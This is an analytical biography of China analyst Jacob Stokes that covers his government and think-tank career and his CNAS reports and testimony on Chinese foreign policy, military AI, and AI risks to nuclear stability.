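# Jacob Stokes: his career and his work on China, military AI and artificial general intelligence

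## Education, government posts and the return to CNAS

Jacob Stokes is an American analyst of China's foreign and military policy. He is a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and deputy director of its Indo-Pacific Security Program. He previously worked on Vice President Joe Biden's national security staff, in Congress and at the US Institute of Peace. His early China work dealt mostly with how Beijing treats its neighbours and competes with the United States. Since 2023 he has also published on military AI, which armed forces use for tasks such as analysing intelligence, supporting decisions or running uncrewed weapons. In August 2026 he published a report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks.

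CNAS describes itself on its donation page as a nonprofit whose research is independent and non-partisan, and which takes no institutional positions on policy. The arguments in Stokes's CNAS reports are therefore his own and his co-authors'.

### Education and the first period at CNAS

Stokes has undergraduate degrees from the University of Missouri and an MA from the Walsh School of Foreign Service at Georgetown University, according to his CNAS profile, *Jacob Stokes*. CNAS doesn't give the years or subjects of the degrees. It also lists the National Security Network, a Washington foreign-policy group, among his employers outside government. The dates of that job aren't public either, but it had ended by April 2021.

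Stokes rejoined CNAS in April 2021. The announcement quoted Lisa Curtis, the director of the Indo-Pacific program, as "thrilled to welcome Jake back", but did not mention his earlier role (CNAS, 2021). He had been the Bacevich Fellow, a position named after First Lieutenant Andrew J. Bacevich Jr. of the US Army. Shawn Brimley, then CNAS's director of studies, introduced him as the 2014 fellow at the annual conference on 11 June 2014, according to CNAS's *Transcript* (2014). It is less clear when he first arrived. A CNAS news item of 11 March 2013 lists him as the author, so he may have been there more than a year before the fellowship, but the evidence is thin because the item is an extract from a newspaper story that quotes somebody else.

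His main publication from this period, *Strategy and Statecraft* (Smith and Stokes 2014), set out eleven problems for American foreign policy, five about the outside world and six about the government's own tools. His co-author, Julianne Smith, directed the CNAS program of the same name. The paper was only partly about China and had little to do with AI. Its central idea, "compounding complexity", was that separate trends act on one another, so that policymakers' difficulties multiply rather than simply add up. Smith and Stokes thought that Russia and China could not replace the United States and might not want to, but that either could try to revise the order in its own region, and that a miscalculation in the process could start a wider war.

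Smith and Stokes discussed China mainly as a country that used coercion below the level at which Washington would respond with force. Their example was the South and East China Seas, where Beijing was slowly advancing its territorial claims. They listed new technology as one of several pressures on the armed forces, alongside shrinking budgets. They acknowledged that the paper was an agenda for later research and not a complete strategy. It is useful for following Stokes's career mainly because it shows him working as a generalist, with China as one case among many.

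### Biden's staff and the link with Colin Kahl

In the White House, Stokes served on Vice President Joe Biden's staff as senior advisor to the national security advisor and as acting special advisor to the vice president for Asia policy. Biden had his own national security advisor, separate from President Barack Obama's. Calling Stokes an "Obama official" is accurate, since the vice president's staff belonged to the Obama administration, but it suggests that he worked in the president's own circle or in a government department, and the biographies support neither.

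CNAS doesn't give dates for Stokes's job on Biden's staff. He was still a CNAS fellow in June 2014, and Biden's term as vice president ended in January 2017, so he most likely held the job between those dates. A biography published by the US Institute of Peace in 2020 is consistent with this if it lists his jobs from latest to earliest, since it begins with Biden's staff and ends with the CNAS fellowship.

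Stokes probably worked under Colin Kahl, with whom he later wrote about AI. Two men served as Biden's national security advisor in those years. Jake Sullivan was the first, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Jake Sullivan* covers his time in the job. Kahl succeeded him in October 2014 and stayed until the administration ended. If Stokes left CNAS after June 2014, most or all of his service was under Kahl. CNAS does not name the advisor he served, so this is inferred from the dates.

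In the acknowledgements of their 2014 report, Smith and Stokes thanked Kahl, then a CNAS colleague, for detailed comments on the draft. Kahl later served as under secretary of defense for policy under Biden and now directs the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies at Stanford, according to the Carnegie Endowment's introduction to an interview with him. Kahl and Stokes co-wrote a report on AI and nuclear weapons in 2025, and had known each other professionally for at least eleven years by the time its successor on AGI appeared.

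### The US-China Commission and the Senate

Stokes was also a professional staff member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congress created the commission in October 2000 to study what trade and economic ties with China mean for American national security. It reports to Congress every year and recommends laws and executive action, according to its *Commission Staff* page. His other congressional job was as foreign and defense policy advisor to Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota.

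Neither job has a published start or end date. Both had ended by 6 June 2019, when he was already at the US Institute of Peace. A contributor's note at Lawfare, a national security publication, also says he worked for the Commission and on Biden's staff before joining the Institute. The note omits Klobuchar's office, and there is no firm earliest date for that post. It is also unclear which of the two congressional jobs came first, or whether both followed his time at the White House.

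In 2024, Stokes returned to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission to testify on military AI. His biography for the hearing noted that he had not previously testified to the Commission.

### The US Institute of Peace and China's neighbours

Stokes was a senior policy analyst in the China program of the US Institute of Peace, which Congress founded to work on preventing and resolving violent conflict. The earliest dated record of him there is a radio interview of 6 June 2019, which the Institute released as *Jacob Stokes on China and Sovereignty* (2019). He said that Beijing guards its own sovereignty closely but is less careful about that of other countries. He pointed to its efforts to influence ethnic Chinese abroad, to infrastructure projects whose terms might let it take over foreign ports or bridges, and to Chinese police and intelligence officers working inside other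 countries.

The host played a clip in which Senator Mitt Romney predicted that China's economy would come to dwarf America's. According to the Institute's transcript, Stokes called Romney's logic "pretty sound" but thought the prediction unlikely to come true, because Chinese growth was tapering off and the country had serious problems at home.

A year later, Stokes (2020) developed the theme in *China's Periphery Diplomacy*, where he examined how Beijing deals with the countries around it and whether its methods work. China has land borders with fourteen states and maritime boundaries with six more, and several of the borders are in dispute. Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's general secretary, made relations with these neighbours a priority at a conference in October 2013. It was the first such meeting on foreign policy since 2006 and the only one wholly about the neighbourhood. Stokes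 gave weight to these details as well as to the speeches, arguing that officials in a party-state learn from them how seriously to take an instruction. The message was repeated at a more formal conference in November 2014.

He found six motives behind the policy:

- protecting China's borders and territorial claims
- sustaining growth through regional trade
- reassuring neighbours, so that they do not form a coalition against China
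- finding partners to offset worsening relations with Washington
- building ties with strong neighbours such as Russia, Japan and India that are separate from those countries' ties with the United States
- starting to build a regional order in which China leads and the United States matters less

The first and third of these conflict, and much of the report follows from that. Every move to enforce a claim in the South China Sea gives the neighbours another reason to want reassurance, but also makes any reassurance harder to believe.

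Trade is the most effective tool he described. He cited a *New York Times* analysis that found that by 2016 every Asian country traded more with China than with the United States. Beijing can also use trade to punish other countries. South Korean companies suffered boycotts after Seoul decided in 2016 to deploy an American missile defence system, and Philippine produce rotted in Chinese ports during a territorial dispute. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, backs up the economic pressure. Stokes ranked it as the second most powerful military in the world. At sea the PLA works alongside the coast guard and a maritime militia of civilian vessels, which lets Beijing raise or lower the pressure gradually.

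Stokes was sceptical about China as a peacemaker. It had appointed envoys for Afghanistan, Burma and North Korea, but he judged that it often cared more about keeping its influence over a conflict than about ending it. He acknowledged that China does not control the outcome in most of these cases. This weakens the charge somewhat, because a mediator can fail even when it wants to succeed.

He judged that the policy had mixed results. Southeast Asians increasingly saw China as the region's dominant power, as Beijing would like, but they did not view it more favourably. In a January 2020 poll of Southeast Asian experts, 71 percent said they worried about China's economic influence and 85 percent about its political and strategic influence. Pew Research Center surveys also showed that favourable views of China fell sharply between 2002 and 2019 in Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, Australia and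 the Philippines.

The link between opinion and behaviour is harder to establish. Stokes held that suspicion of China had led its neighbours to balance against it, citing the growth of security cooperation among Asian states. That cooperation has grown, but it can have more than one cause. He also observed that Japan was hedging against the uncertain direction of American policy, and a government with doubts about Washington would look for other partners too. The polls are adequate evidence of wariness towards China, but it remains unclear how much of the new cooperation that wariness explains.

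The report ends with two possible futures. In one, China keeps using diplomacy as the political part of a bid for dominance. In the other, it settles some disputes by compromise, starting with confidence-building measures such as hotlines, notifications and shared rules, which make rivals less likely to misread each other. Stokes suggested that Beijing could stop using fishermen and militia as proxies in territorial disputes and ensure that its military behaves professionally. He did not expect this soon, because territory is central to the Party's nationalism and he thought the trend was moving in the wrong direction.

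He advised Washington to document and expose Chinese coercion carefully and without exaggeration, to offer Asian countries real alternatives to Chinese money, and to have a strategy for Asia as a whole instead of one for China alone. He also wanted the United States to cooperate with Beijing where it could, naming Afghanistan and, with less confidence, North Korea. Where their interests clashed, the two governments could settle for not obstructing each other.

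Stokes discussed AI briefly in both the interview and the report, each time as a means of political control. In the radio interview, he described how the Chinese authorities used facial recognition and other AI to track the population of Xinjiang, the western region where they were holding more than a million members of Muslim minorities in camps. In the 2020 report, he cited a Freedom House finding that Chinese firms had sold AI surveillance systems to Burma, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Pakistan. He did not discuss what AI might do for the PLA in either.

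### The return to CNAS

CNAS announced on 15 April 2021 that Stokes had joined the Indo-Pacific Security Program as a fellow. His subjects were to be US-China relations, Chinese foreign policy and Asian security. In October that year he published a policy brief, *Tangled Threats*, on how Washington should handle China and North Korea together. (The title sometimes appears as "Tangled Threads", a slip that CNAS itself made in a later announcement. Christopher Andrä-Hampf (2022), who reviewed the brief in German, has it right.)

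Stokes had already encountered this problem at the Institute of Peace. In *China's Periphery Diplomacy*, he wrote that Beijing's weak enforcement of sanctions in 2018 and 2019 eased the pressure on Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, enough for him to avoid concessions on his nuclear weapons. If that is right, American pressure on North Korea works only as well as China allows, and a North Korea policy that ignores China policy will fail. The brief treats the two countries as interlinked. According to CNAS's summary (2021), Stokes recommended a blend of "calibrated pressure and results-oriented engagement", with the deliberately modest aim of "problem-management rather than problem-solving".

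He applied this to four areas, arguing that Washington should shape its relations with Beijing over the Korean Peninsula, talk to Pyongyang on political and security matters, coordinate with South Korea, and promote stable deterrence in the region. Stable deterrence is close to what specialists call crisis stability, in which neither side in a crisis has a strong reason to strike first or escalate. Managing the problem leaves North Korea with its nuclear weapons for the time being. The argument for accepting this is that years of trying to solve the problem outright, from the Six-Party Talks of 2003 to 2009 through the summits of 2018 and 2019, had not removed them.

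CNAS (2022) promoted Stokes to senior fellow on 25 October 2022 and credited him with having "significantly expanded" its work on US-China relations. He later became deputy director of the program. CNAS's profile of him lists this title but does not give the date of the promotion. It came after February 2024, when the US-China Commission still listed him only as a senior fellow. By 2024 he was also a term member of the Council on Foreign Relations.

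In 2021 and 2022 CNAS listed his field as "Chinese foreign policy"; by February 2024 it had changed this to "Chinese foreign and military policy". Curtis had already praised his research on China's foreign and military policy on the day he was hired, so the change is smaller than it looks. None of these descriptions includes AI, but his CNAS profile names two of his reports, and one is the 2023 study of military AI that he wrote with Alexander Sullivan. The other, *Atomic Strait*, is about China's nuclear buildup and Taiwan.

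## The 2023 report and 2024 testimony on military AI

Stokes published his first major work on AI, the CNAS report *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI*, on 25 July 2023, a little over two years after rejoining CNAS. He wrote it with Alexander Sullivan, an adjunct fellow who studied US-China relations, maritime security and the modernisation of Asian militaries, with help from Noah Greene, a research assistant. Stokes and Sullivan planned the report around what they knew best, China and Asian security. They did not analyse the American approach to military AI in depth, partly because it lay outside their expertise, and they referred readers to other books on it.

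Greene worked for CNAS's AI Safety and Stability project, which was launched in August 2022 to study how AI might fail in military and intelligence work, and how one country's use of it might make others less secure (CNAS 2022). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid for the project, and five CNAS programs took part, including Stokes's. None of the project's main lines of work at launch was about China, but its web page, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability*, has since listed one on how China makes decisions about AI and how Chinese advances might affect stability between China and the United States. That is very close to the subject of the 2023 report. The page also lists Stokes as one of the project's experts.

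The project clearly had some part in the report. Greene was on its staff, and the day after the report came out, CNAS's *Sharper* (2023), a digest of work on AI safety and stability, opened with it. It is less clear whether Open Philanthropy's grant paid for the report. CNAS leaves it out of the project's reading list, and CNAS (2023) names no funder in its press release. In his 2024 testimony, Stokes credited colleagues in the project with "technical insights" and added that the policy views were his alone. The most likely explanation for his move into AI is that CNAS already had people who understood the technology and needed someone who understood the PLA.

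### What Beijing wants from AI

The report starts from two trends, the worsening rivalry between the United States and China and the rapid improvement of AI. Stokes and Sullivan asked how Washington could manage the "strategic risks" that arise where the two meet. They defined these as increased risks of armed conflict, or of the threat of nuclear war, between the two countries. They avoided the more common term "strategic stability" because it has many competing definitions, some of which cover only the balance of nuclear forces. Under their definition, a better-maintained Chinese air force counts as a danger if it makes a conventional war more likely, though it would hardly count under a definition limited to nuclear forces.

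According to the CNAS report, Beijing wants AI to help grow the economy, deal with social problems and keep the Communist Party in power. Its military aim is "intelligentization", or building AI and other new technologies into the whole force to gain an edge over the United States.

Stokes explains the reasoning behind this most clearly in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), written testimony that he adapted partly from the report. China used to describe modernisation as a sequence that began with modern equipment, then added networks to connect it, and then AI. In 2020 it set a goal of speeding up all three together by 2027. The PLA's plan for fighting the United States is based on the idea that networks make American forces strong but also dependent on one another. China could therefore attack the links, such as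 satellites, communications and supply systems, instead of fighting ship against ship. Finding those links in a moving battle requires processing more data than people can handle in time, so the plan needs AI.

Stokes doubted that money and ambition would be enough. He described several obstacles:

- The PLA could imitate or steal technology during earlier stages of its modernisation, but intelligentization requires it to invent new weapons and new ways of using them, while American and allied export controls restrict its supplies.
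- It lacks skilled people, and its services may not share. The Strategic Support Force, which handled space, cyber and electronic warfare, seemed to control most of the AI money. (China broke up that force in April 2024.)
- The Party insists on controlling the army, and commanders may distrust systems whose reasoning they cannot follow.
- Ageing ships and aircraft will cost more to run, which leaves less for AI, and a weak economy would make this worse.

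He acknowledged that the point about control could also support the opposite conclusion, since Chinese leaders might trust a programmable machine more than they trust their officers. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a June 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supports much of the list. It drew on writing by Chinese defence experts, who worried about data, sensors, testing and trust.

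### The five pathways to instability

Stokes and Sullivan identified five "pathways" by which military AI can raise the risk of conflict. In his 2024 testimony, Stokes explained how most of them work.

Stokes considered a gradual shift in the military balance perhaps the most likely danger. AI can improve maintenance, logistics, training and staff work, so that the PLA gets more fighting power for each renminbi. It can also improve combat systems, for example through drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Each improvement may be small, but if together they give China an advantage, the risk of war could rise, presumably because a government that expects to win is harder to deter. Such a shift is difficult to measure, and AI would be only one of its causes.

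Another pathway is AI's effect on decision-making. AI can shorten the time leaders have to decide, give them bad information, or help an opponent flood their debates with propaganda.

Uncrewed autonomous systems create a different problem. Leaders may deliberately escalate by sending a drone where they would not risk a pilot. The other side may mistake a drone's action for a provocation. A drone may also malfunction.

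In intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, AI's main strength is finding patterns in huge amounts of data. It could also make new kinds of surveillance practical where few rules exist, and Stokes gave some surveillance balloons as an example. He said less here about how better surveillance would lead to fighting. In the testimony, he discussed nuclear weapons separately and warned that AI might one day help track the mobile missiles and submarines that a country relies on to survive a first strike.

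The remaining pathway concerns command, control and communications, the systems through which commanders direct their forces. AI could strengthen a country's systems and help it attack its opponent's. If each side fears losing contact with its forces early in a war, each has a reason to strike first. Stokes called this "use or lose" pressure, which is the opposite of crisis stability.

Several of these could combine in a crisis. Suppose the PLA is exercising near Taiwan when a software fault sends an American drone boat into a Chinese patrol vessel. A Chinese AI system trained mostly on peacetime traffic labels the collision an attack. Chinese officers have a few minutes to respond, so they jam American communications nearby. The American commander cannot tell whether the jamming is local or the start of a wider attack on the fleet's networks. Waiting could mean losing contact with other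 ships, so the commander strikes the jammers.

Neither government wanted a battle, and each step follows from treating an error or an ambiguous act as deliberate. A CSET policy brief describes similar mechanisms, in which poorly trained or insecure systems can put bad information into decisions and interfering with an opponent's AI can cause unforeseen failures. In the example, a working hotline, or an officer with time to question the label, might be enough to stop the process.

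There is some evidence that AI matters less to leaders in a crisis than this suggests. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes crisis games held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The researchers randomly varied what players knew about a rival's level of AI, and this had no observable effect on the players' strategy. The result counts against the idea that an opponent's AI alone makes leaders behave more recklessly. It provides little evidence about accidents or false alarms, because the researchers didn't test what happens when a system fails.

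### The recommendations and the tension between them

The CNAS report makes nine recommendations. Some are competitive, calling on Washington to constrain China's progress in AI for military and repressive purposes, keep American military AI at the cutting edge, and gather more intelligence on what the PLA has. The report also recommends steps the United States can take without Beijing's agreement, including writing and following norms for responsible military AI and promoting them with allies and in international bodies.

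The diplomatic recommendations are to negotiate confidence-building measures on military AI, keep seeking general crisis-management channels, and make military AI a basic part of talks on nuclear weapons. Stokes and Sullivan also wanted Washington to reduce dangers that AI doesn't cause but could make worse through its speed and unpredictability.

Doing all of this at once is hard. A stronger American force addresses the fear of a Chinese military advantage, but most of the other pathways involve both countries' machines. An American drone can malfunction as easily as a Chinese one, and American AI aimed at Chinese command networks creates the same pressure to strike early. Stokes conceded part of this in 2024, when he wrote that Chinese experts feared American AI could undermine their nuclear deterrent, and that this might be one of several reasons for China's nuclear buildup. Beijing also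 has little incentive to accept rules from a government that is restricting its technology, particularly if the rules would preserve an American lead.

The 2023 report recommended keeping the restrictions narrow and pursuing the different policies at the same time. It said Washington should act boldly against military and repressive uses of AI but avoid "self-defeating steps". In his testimony, Stokes said this meant coordinating with allies and paying attention to markets, because most AI innovation is commercial. He wanted talks to go ahead with modest expectations and called them "just one pillar" of a wider strategy.

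The commercial origin of AI also makes narrow limits difficult, though the report's call for them is sensible. In an October 2023 interview with The Wire China, Stokes (2023) said that AI innovations were moving from civilian to military use, whereas many advanced technologies of the Cold War had moved the other way. A chip used to train a shopping assistant can also train a system for finding ships. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages the PLA to use civilian technology, makes civilian and military uses even harder to separate. A control strict enough to hinder the PLA will therefore hurt Chinese companies too, and Beijing will probably see it as an attempt to hold back the whole economy.

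Beijing's record in crises is another reason for doubt. An article in Lawfare described how China cut channels of communication after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the balloon incident of 2023, it ignored calls from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. American officials quoted in the article believed that China used risky manoeuvres to push US forces into changing their lawful operations. If they are right, the danger gives Beijing leverage that a hotline would reduce. Stokes and Sullivan knew that these channels had "persistent challenges" and recommended pursuing them anyway.

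The advice that depends least on Beijing is more convincing. CNAS ran a tabletop wargame with the Hoover Institution in which experts considered safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused them or agreed and then broke them, as Breaking Defense (2024) reported. CNAS (2024) published the results in a separate report that March. Such rules can prevent American drones and vessels from starting an incident, even though they can't control what Chinese ones do.

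The 2023 report seems to have attracted little detailed criticism in print. *China's military AI advances likely to raise risk of US conflict*, Wang's article in the South China Morning Post, relayed the report's warning about conflict and its account of the obstacles facing the PLA.

### The testimony of February 2024

On 1 February 2024, Stokes testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, where he had once been on the staff. The commission published the hearing in *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). His task was to explain what the PLA was doing with AI, which was difficult to do from public evidence. He warned the commissioners at the start that AI is mostly intangible, that it changes quickly and that China keeps its military uses secret.

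Stokes saw a large gap between research and use. China was experimenting widely, but there was little public information about specific AI systems in service. He cited an earlier CSET study of 343 PLA equipment contracts, which had found seven areas of interest:

- intelligent and autonomous vehicles
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance
- predictive maintenance and logistics
- information and electronic warfare
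- simulation and training
- command and control
- automatic target recognition

China was the world's largest exporter of military drones, and its commercial companies were very good at flying them in swarms. Stokes cautioned against reading too much into this. A person may still control a drone's every movement from a distance, so the number of drones is a poor measure of their autonomy. He judged that no lethal PLA weapon appeared to have meaningful AI-enabled autonomy. He also noted that China's official position on regulating such weapons was ambiguous and would allow it to build them later.

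He found software harder to assess because satellites cannot photograph it. The PLA probably already used basic AI for some surveillance tasks, and would probably adopt it early for maintenance and supply, where civilian companies had similar tools. The image recognition and biometric data that China had developed to police its own population likely also helped the PLA.

Stokes expected China to adopt AI for command and control in three steps. It would first use AI in cyberattacks on an opponent's communications, then to direct drones, choose artillery targets and plan battles, and only much later to inform strategic or political decisions. He thought China would hesitate over the third step because the technology was immature and the Party wanted tight control, above all of nuclear weapons.

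He condensed the report's nine recommendations into five. He barely changed the advice to constrain China's military AI narrowly, build American capabilities and collect more intelligence. He asked Congress directly to support American efforts to build agreement on rules, norms and institutions for military AI. He also wanted the Pentagon to reform how it buys equipment and sometimes prioritize future capabilities over existing ones, so that it could still deter China in five to fifteen years.

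Stokes was more specific about talks with Beijing than the report's summary was. He said the two governments could rank military uses of AI by risk, exchange selected information about how they test their systems, and apply the principle that humans must always be involved in actions related to nuclear weapons. These are small requests, and the exchange on testing would be useful only if each side believed the other.

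In the six months since the report, diplomacy had changed more than the military situation. China proposed its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in Britain in November. That month, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Forty-seven states had endorsed an American declaration on responsible military AI. In January 2024, Bloomberg reported corruption in China's missile forces, which Stokes cited as a sign of what could go wrong with AI programmes.

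In both the 2023 report and the 2024 testimony, Stokes expected AI to bring mainly "incremental and narrow" changes over the next several years, though he thought some later ones could be revolutionary.

### The PLA's AI purchases in later evidence

Much better evidence about the PLA's intentions is now available. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of CSET studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (public invitations for companies to bid on a project) that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They translated the requests with a language model and then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. The requests cover the period in which Stokes wrote both the report and the testimony, so they are a fair test of his account.

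The PLA's requests support Stokes's account of broad experimentation. The PLA wanted tools to combine data from many sensors, identify ships and ground targets, track satellites and defend its networks. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to create and detect deepfakes, a subject that Stokes had left to another witness at the hearing. Most of the projects were small, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out ideas quickly.

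Probasco and colleagues could not determine whether the PLA adopted anything the projects produced, so Stokes's caution about systems in service still looks reasonable for early 2024. The study also doesn't settle his claim about autonomous weapons, since it largely excluded robotics and autonomous vehicles, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. China displayed autonomous combat aircraft and other uncrewed systems at a parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade shows that the hardware exists, but it is weak evidence of how much the systems can do without human control.

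The requests fit less well with his prediction that China would hesitate to use AI in strategic decisions. The PLA was already seeking systems to follow world events, forecast political tension and unrest, and support strategic choices. Such tools advise leaders rather than decide for them, so the prediction may still hold in a strict sense, but the interest came earlier than his three steps would suggest. The CSET researchers think the PLA wants decision aids partly because it lacks confidence in its officers, which supports Stokes's suggestion that leaders might trust machines over people.

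His list of obstacles also needs some revision. China's state defence companies have struggled to develop the necessary technology, as he might have expected, but the PLA has responded by seeking civilian suppliers. The short deadlines suggest that its bureaucracy can move quickly on small projects, though many requests excluded companies less than three years old.

The PLA still asked for advanced chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and for models trained on American hardware, including DeepSeek's. This is consistent with Stokes's warning in 2024 that China would keep finding ways around export controls and that Washington would have to keep updating them. Probasco and colleagues concluded that relaxing the controls would help the PLA, and also recommended talks with Beijing on using AI decision aids responsibly. Their advice, like his, has a tension between restriction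 and negotiation.

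## The work on China's nuclear forces and AI

CNAS published Stokes's *Atomic Strait* in February 2023, five months before his first AI report. It examined what China's nuclear buildup means for Taiwan and the United States. China then had more than 400 warheads, and Stokes thought it might have 700 by 2027. China was also digging at least 300 new missile silos and consolidating its ability to launch nuclear weapons from land, sea and air. Stokes looked at what might slow the buildup, such as limited stocks of fissile material, competing military spending and China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. He concluded that nearly all of these constraints had weakened or soon could.

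In a crisis over Taiwan, he wrote, China could use its arsenal to resist American nuclear threats, threaten a nuclear strike to keep American forces out, or carry out a limited detonation to make Taiwan and the United States give in. He advised Washington to complete its planned nuclear modernisation without treating an arms race as a strategy in itself, and to include nuclear weapons in its planning and exercises for Taiwan. He also wanted Taiwan to have stronger conventional forces but not seek nuclear weapons, and called for "tough-minded" talks with Beijing.

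His forecast now looks low. The Pentagon put China's stockpile at 200 warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2024, and projected 1,000 by 2030, according to the Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026). Steady growth from 2024 to 2030 would give China about 800 in 2027.

Stokes returned to the subject in March 2025 with a policy brief, CNAS's *Assessing China’s Nuclear Decision-Making* (2025), which looks at Beijing's choices through three "lenses":

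- **Leadership.** Xi probably believes that nuclear weapons bring prestige and are becoming more relevant, but it is less clear how useful he thinks they are.
- **Weapons systems and military organisations.** A bigger arsenal gives Chinese leaders new options, which may in time change what they want to do. They would have to act through a PLA that is often corrupt.
- **Official policy and doctrine.** Beijing may gain influence in the developing world by saying that it stays out of arms races. Its no-first-use pledge would face a real test only in something like a major war over Taiwan, when it would have "massive incentives" to reinterpret or abandon it.

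The point about no first use concerns incentives and isn't evidence that China plans to break the pledge, but it explains why Stokes wanted better information. He asked for an intelligence assessment of how Xi views specific nuclear crises, more explanation from China of its nuclear policies, and an exchange of information about missile tests. AI is not one of the brief's three lenses, although the brief appeared only five weeks after his main work on AI and nuclear weapons.

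### Three nuclear powers instead of two

CNAS published *Averting AI Armageddon* on 13 February 2025. Stokes wrote it with Colin Kahl, who had been under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, and with Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker, the director and an adjunct fellow of CNAS's Transatlantic Security Program. The paper is part of a CNAS series that began with the 2023 report on China's military AI and continued with a study of Russia's. The four wrote for foreign-policy generalists and mostly brought together existing research.

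They argued that China's buildup had replaced a nuclear order led by the United States and Russia with "a more volatile tripolar one". *The AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a 2025 CNAS press release, more cautiously describes the old order as only starting to give way. That caution is reasonable because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, and the Pentagon's projection for China in 2030 is still below that.

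Stokes and his co-authors pointed out that Washington's relations with Beijing and Moscow were getting worse while the two were coordinating more. American planners therefore have to consider fighting both. This three-way rivalry is unstable because no set of arsenals can satisfy three powers that each want to match the other two combined, whereas equal forces can satisfy two powers that each want to match the other. If the United States has as many warheads as Russia and China together, Russia has fewer than the United States and China together, and so has a reason to build more.

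The numbers matter only if governments think they need to match their rivals. A country that can absorb a first strike and still retaliate may feel safe with far fewer weapons. But American opinion has been moving away from this view. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many observers think existing US forces and strategy cannot deter two nuclear peers at once, though it complains that nobody has studied the problem systematically. *Strategic stability in a new era*, a review from the US Air Force Academy, points out that uncertainty about China's motives makes matters worse.

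The expiry of New START in February 2026, without a successor, is good evidence for the CNAS argument. China was not a party to the treaty, but according to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, American worries about China's buildup were one of the main obstacles to extending it, along with Russia's war in Ukraine.

### How AI could raise or lower the risk

The CNAS report divides the dangers into three categories. One is nuclear command, control and communications, which includes early warning. Another is the structure of the nuclear balance, including whether each country's forces could survive a first strike. The last is "entanglement", in which conventional weapons or networks that use AI become mixed up with nuclear ones.

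Participants in a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) agreed that militaries were already using AI in some command systems, including for early warning and signals processing. It could filter out false alarms or analyse data sooner, leaving leaders more time to think, but it could also produce a convincing false alarm. The participants worried more about results designed for a quick decision than about those people can check without time pressure. According to a news summary, StratNews Global's *Study Flags Perils Of Mixing AI With Nuclear Weapons*, the CNAS report also returned to the 2023 concern that AI could rush leaders' decisions.

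AI could also help an attacker find submarines and mobile missiles by combining data from many sensors. The article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats the ability to strike back as the fundamental issue. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, doubted that AI would remove that ability, because the sea is vast and noisy and missile crews can use decoys, tunnels and camouflage. An attacker would also have to find all the submarines and missiles at once. If it had an independent 90 percent chance of locating each of six submarines, its chance of locating all six would be 53 percent.

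That should reassure a government that trusts the calculation. But a government that fears losing its deterrent may build more warheads or plan to launch sooner, long before the deterrent is lost. Stokes had reported in 2024 that Chinese experts already feared China could lose its deterrent because of American AI.

Entanglement can start with an attack that has no nuclear purpose. An AI-enabled cyberattack meant to disrupt the guidance of conventional missiles might disable a satellite that also carries warnings of nuclear attack. The victim could conclude that its nuclear forces were the target. AI could also make such attacks less likely if it helped defenders protect satellites and networks well enough that attacking them was no longer worthwhile.

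Stokes and his co-authors therefore thought the risk from AI differs from one use to another, depending on which tasks people still do, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

### A false alarm, step by step

Stokes noted in his March 2025 brief that China was moving some forces to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judged that China probably lacks a safeguard called dual phenomenology, which requires two different kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and ground radar, to agree before anyone treats an alarm as real. They thought Beijing would probably look for a technical solution and noted optimism in China that AI could recognise false alarms.

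Suppose, to take invented figures, that on any day of a severe crisis there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an American attack. A sensor detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. When it sounds, the probability that an attack is under way is

(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9 percent.

About ten alarms in eleven are false, even though the sensor is quite accurate, because real attacks are so rare. If AI cut false alarms to one day in 100,000, the probability that an alarm was real would rise to about 91 percent. With a second, independent sensor of the original quality, an alarm from both would be right about 99 percent of the time, because both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days.

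If one AI program interprets the data from both sensors, and faults in that program cause a tenth of the false alarms, those faults trigger both alarms together on one day in 10,000. The probability of a real attack when both sound then falls to about 50 percent. The officers on duty still see two sensors agree and have no obvious reason to be less confident. If missiles would land in a few minutes, the officers have little time to look for the fault. If they also believe that American AI has found their mobile launchers, they have a reason not to wait.

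A person makes the launch decision in every version of this example. Keeping a person in that role is therefore a weak protection unless they have the time and independent information to disagree with the machine's output.

### Human control and the Biden-Xi statement

In the CNAS report, Stokes and his co-authors recommended that Washington develop technical and political criteria for when and how people must stay involved in any process connected with nuclear weapons. This would include warning and communications as well as the launch order. The United States had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for the use of nuclear weapons (War on the Rocks, 2024).

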